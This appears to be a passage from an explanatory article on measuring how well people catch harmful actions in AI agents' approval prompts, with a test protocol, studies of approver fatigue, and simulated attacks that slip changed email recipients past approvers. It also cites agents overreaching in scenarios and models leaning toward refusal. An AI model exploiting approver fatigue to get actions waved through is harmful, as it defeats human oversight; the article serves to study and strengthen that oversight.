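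The number of scenarios matters too. In Yan's study, 88% of people who decided on every action allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, and 21% allowed it to post publicly that they were travelling. Both actions counted as overreach. Leaving out the airport call would raise the group's catch rate from 60% to 68%, a change as large as the one between the log and the organised facts. If a test has only seven harmful actions, its result will depend on which seven the researcher picked, however many people take part.

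### A test protocol

A test of two prompts for the shared drive could go as follows:

1. Write each scenario in two versions that differ in one decisive fact, such as 37 contracts in the folder or none.
2. To test wording or layout, put the same facts in both prompts. To test whether a fact helps, add only that fact.
3. Recruit people for ordinary work with an agent, without telling them that the study concerns approval, and explain its purpose afterwards.
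4. Let each person answer 50 to 100 routine prompts, and replace one of them, at a random position, with the test prompt. Half of the people get the harmful version.
5. Change only the text on the screen, so that pressing Allow can't delete anything.
6. Straight after the answer, ask what the action would have done and how sure the person is of having answered correctly.
7. Report the catch rate, the false refusal rate, d′ and c, with intervals that allow for differences between scenarios.

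The harmless version should look about as alarming as the harmful one. For example, if the harmful one deletes thousands of files without a backup, the harmless one should too. Otherwise, people could answer correctly by refusing anything big. Phishing research has the same problem. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), people recognised phishing emails more easily when they contained more warning signs. The collection also includes genuine emails with some of the same signs, without which people could score well just by being suspicious. Participants in the training study *Alexa, What’s a Phishing Email?* often flagged legitimate messages. One decided that an email from a mayor's office was phishing because it relied on the mayor's authority.

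People who know what a test is about may also do unusually well. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, participants classified about three-quarters of emails correctly, and the paper suggests this may be because they knew they had to separate phishing from genuine messages. They chose to look for more information only 8% of the time for phishing emails and 7% for genuine ones. Researchers should record whether approvers open the folder before they answer, since a good prompt might lead them to check more often in the harmful version.

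Anthropic's planted-command test followed several of these steps, but the published results include no matched harmless command, so the fall in the catch rate during a session, from about 17% to 5%, has two possible explanations. If testers refused 3% of harmless prompts throughout, d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, which means they became much worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. If they refused 3% early on and 0.5% later, d′ stayed the same and they only became more willing to press Allow. Both are dangerous, but the first suggests that people had stopped reading, while the second suggests that they were still reading but wanted stronger evidence before they refused.

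Asking people how confident they are shows whether they know when they might be wrong. Hossain and colleagues scored confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between how sure people were and whether they were right, so lower is better. The score improved from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the organised facts. Most of that improvement came from people being right more often, since someone who always reported a confidence equal to the group's accuracy would have scored 0.216 and 0.155. Researchers should compare the score with this baseline before concluding that an interface made people better at knowing when to doubt themselves.

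The protocol needs many people because each person supplies only one test answer. Getting 460 harmful and 460 harmless answers for each of two prompts would take 1,840 people, compared with the 1,053 in Anthropic's test. Even then, between 0.5% and 1% of the prompts would be harmful, at least five times the rate of one in 1,000. A practical compromise is to vary the share of harmful prompts between groups, say from 20% to 1%, and see how quickly the catch rate falls. Hossain and colleagues also call for studies that vary this share.

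Testers would still have less to lose than people working on their own projects. A bonus that shrinks when they approve a harmful action, and shrinks a little when they refuse a harmless one, would make up some of the difference.

### Models and simulations can't stand in for people

Testing prompts on language models instead of people would be much cheaper. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala and colleagues compared 15 models for $8.48 in model charges, including those for a model they later excluded. But they say that neither their models nor their simulated approvers are evidence about people.

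A simulated approver's behavior reflects only the researchers' assumptions. In one case, the researchers set the approver to overlook a change in the first part of an email address 20% of the time, and attacks that depended on changing a recipient in this way succeeded 20% of the time against several designs. The researchers also simulated fatigue by making each prompt raise the chance of approval. Attacks succeeded 35% of the time when the software asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. But the ranking of the policies, which a designer would want to know, changed with the assumed strength of fatigue.

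Models read the prompts, but in these tests they judged each request separately, so the tests couldn't show the effects of boredom or of learning that harm is rare. The models also leaned towards refusal. Those that reviewed restaurant recommendations had a c between −1.59 and −0.94, while the volunteers in the four-interface experiment had a c between 0.19 and 0.75. The tasks were different, so the gap is only suggestive, but a designer who tuned a prompt to make models refuse less could easily make people, who already lean towards approval, approve even more.

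Asking the same models more often adds little information either. Each model in the 15-model comparison answered every item three times under settings that add randomness, and its three answers all matched on at least 91% of items. The 6,120 decisions therefore contain far less information than 6,120 decisions by different people would.

Models are still useful for a quick check before a test with people. If a model can't distinguish the two versions of the shared-drive prompt, the prompt may lack the decisive fact. If it can, the fact is on the screen, and researchers can start finding out whether people notice it. When a product uses a model as its approver, that model is the right one to test, and the developer should also measure its false refusals at a realistic rate of harm.
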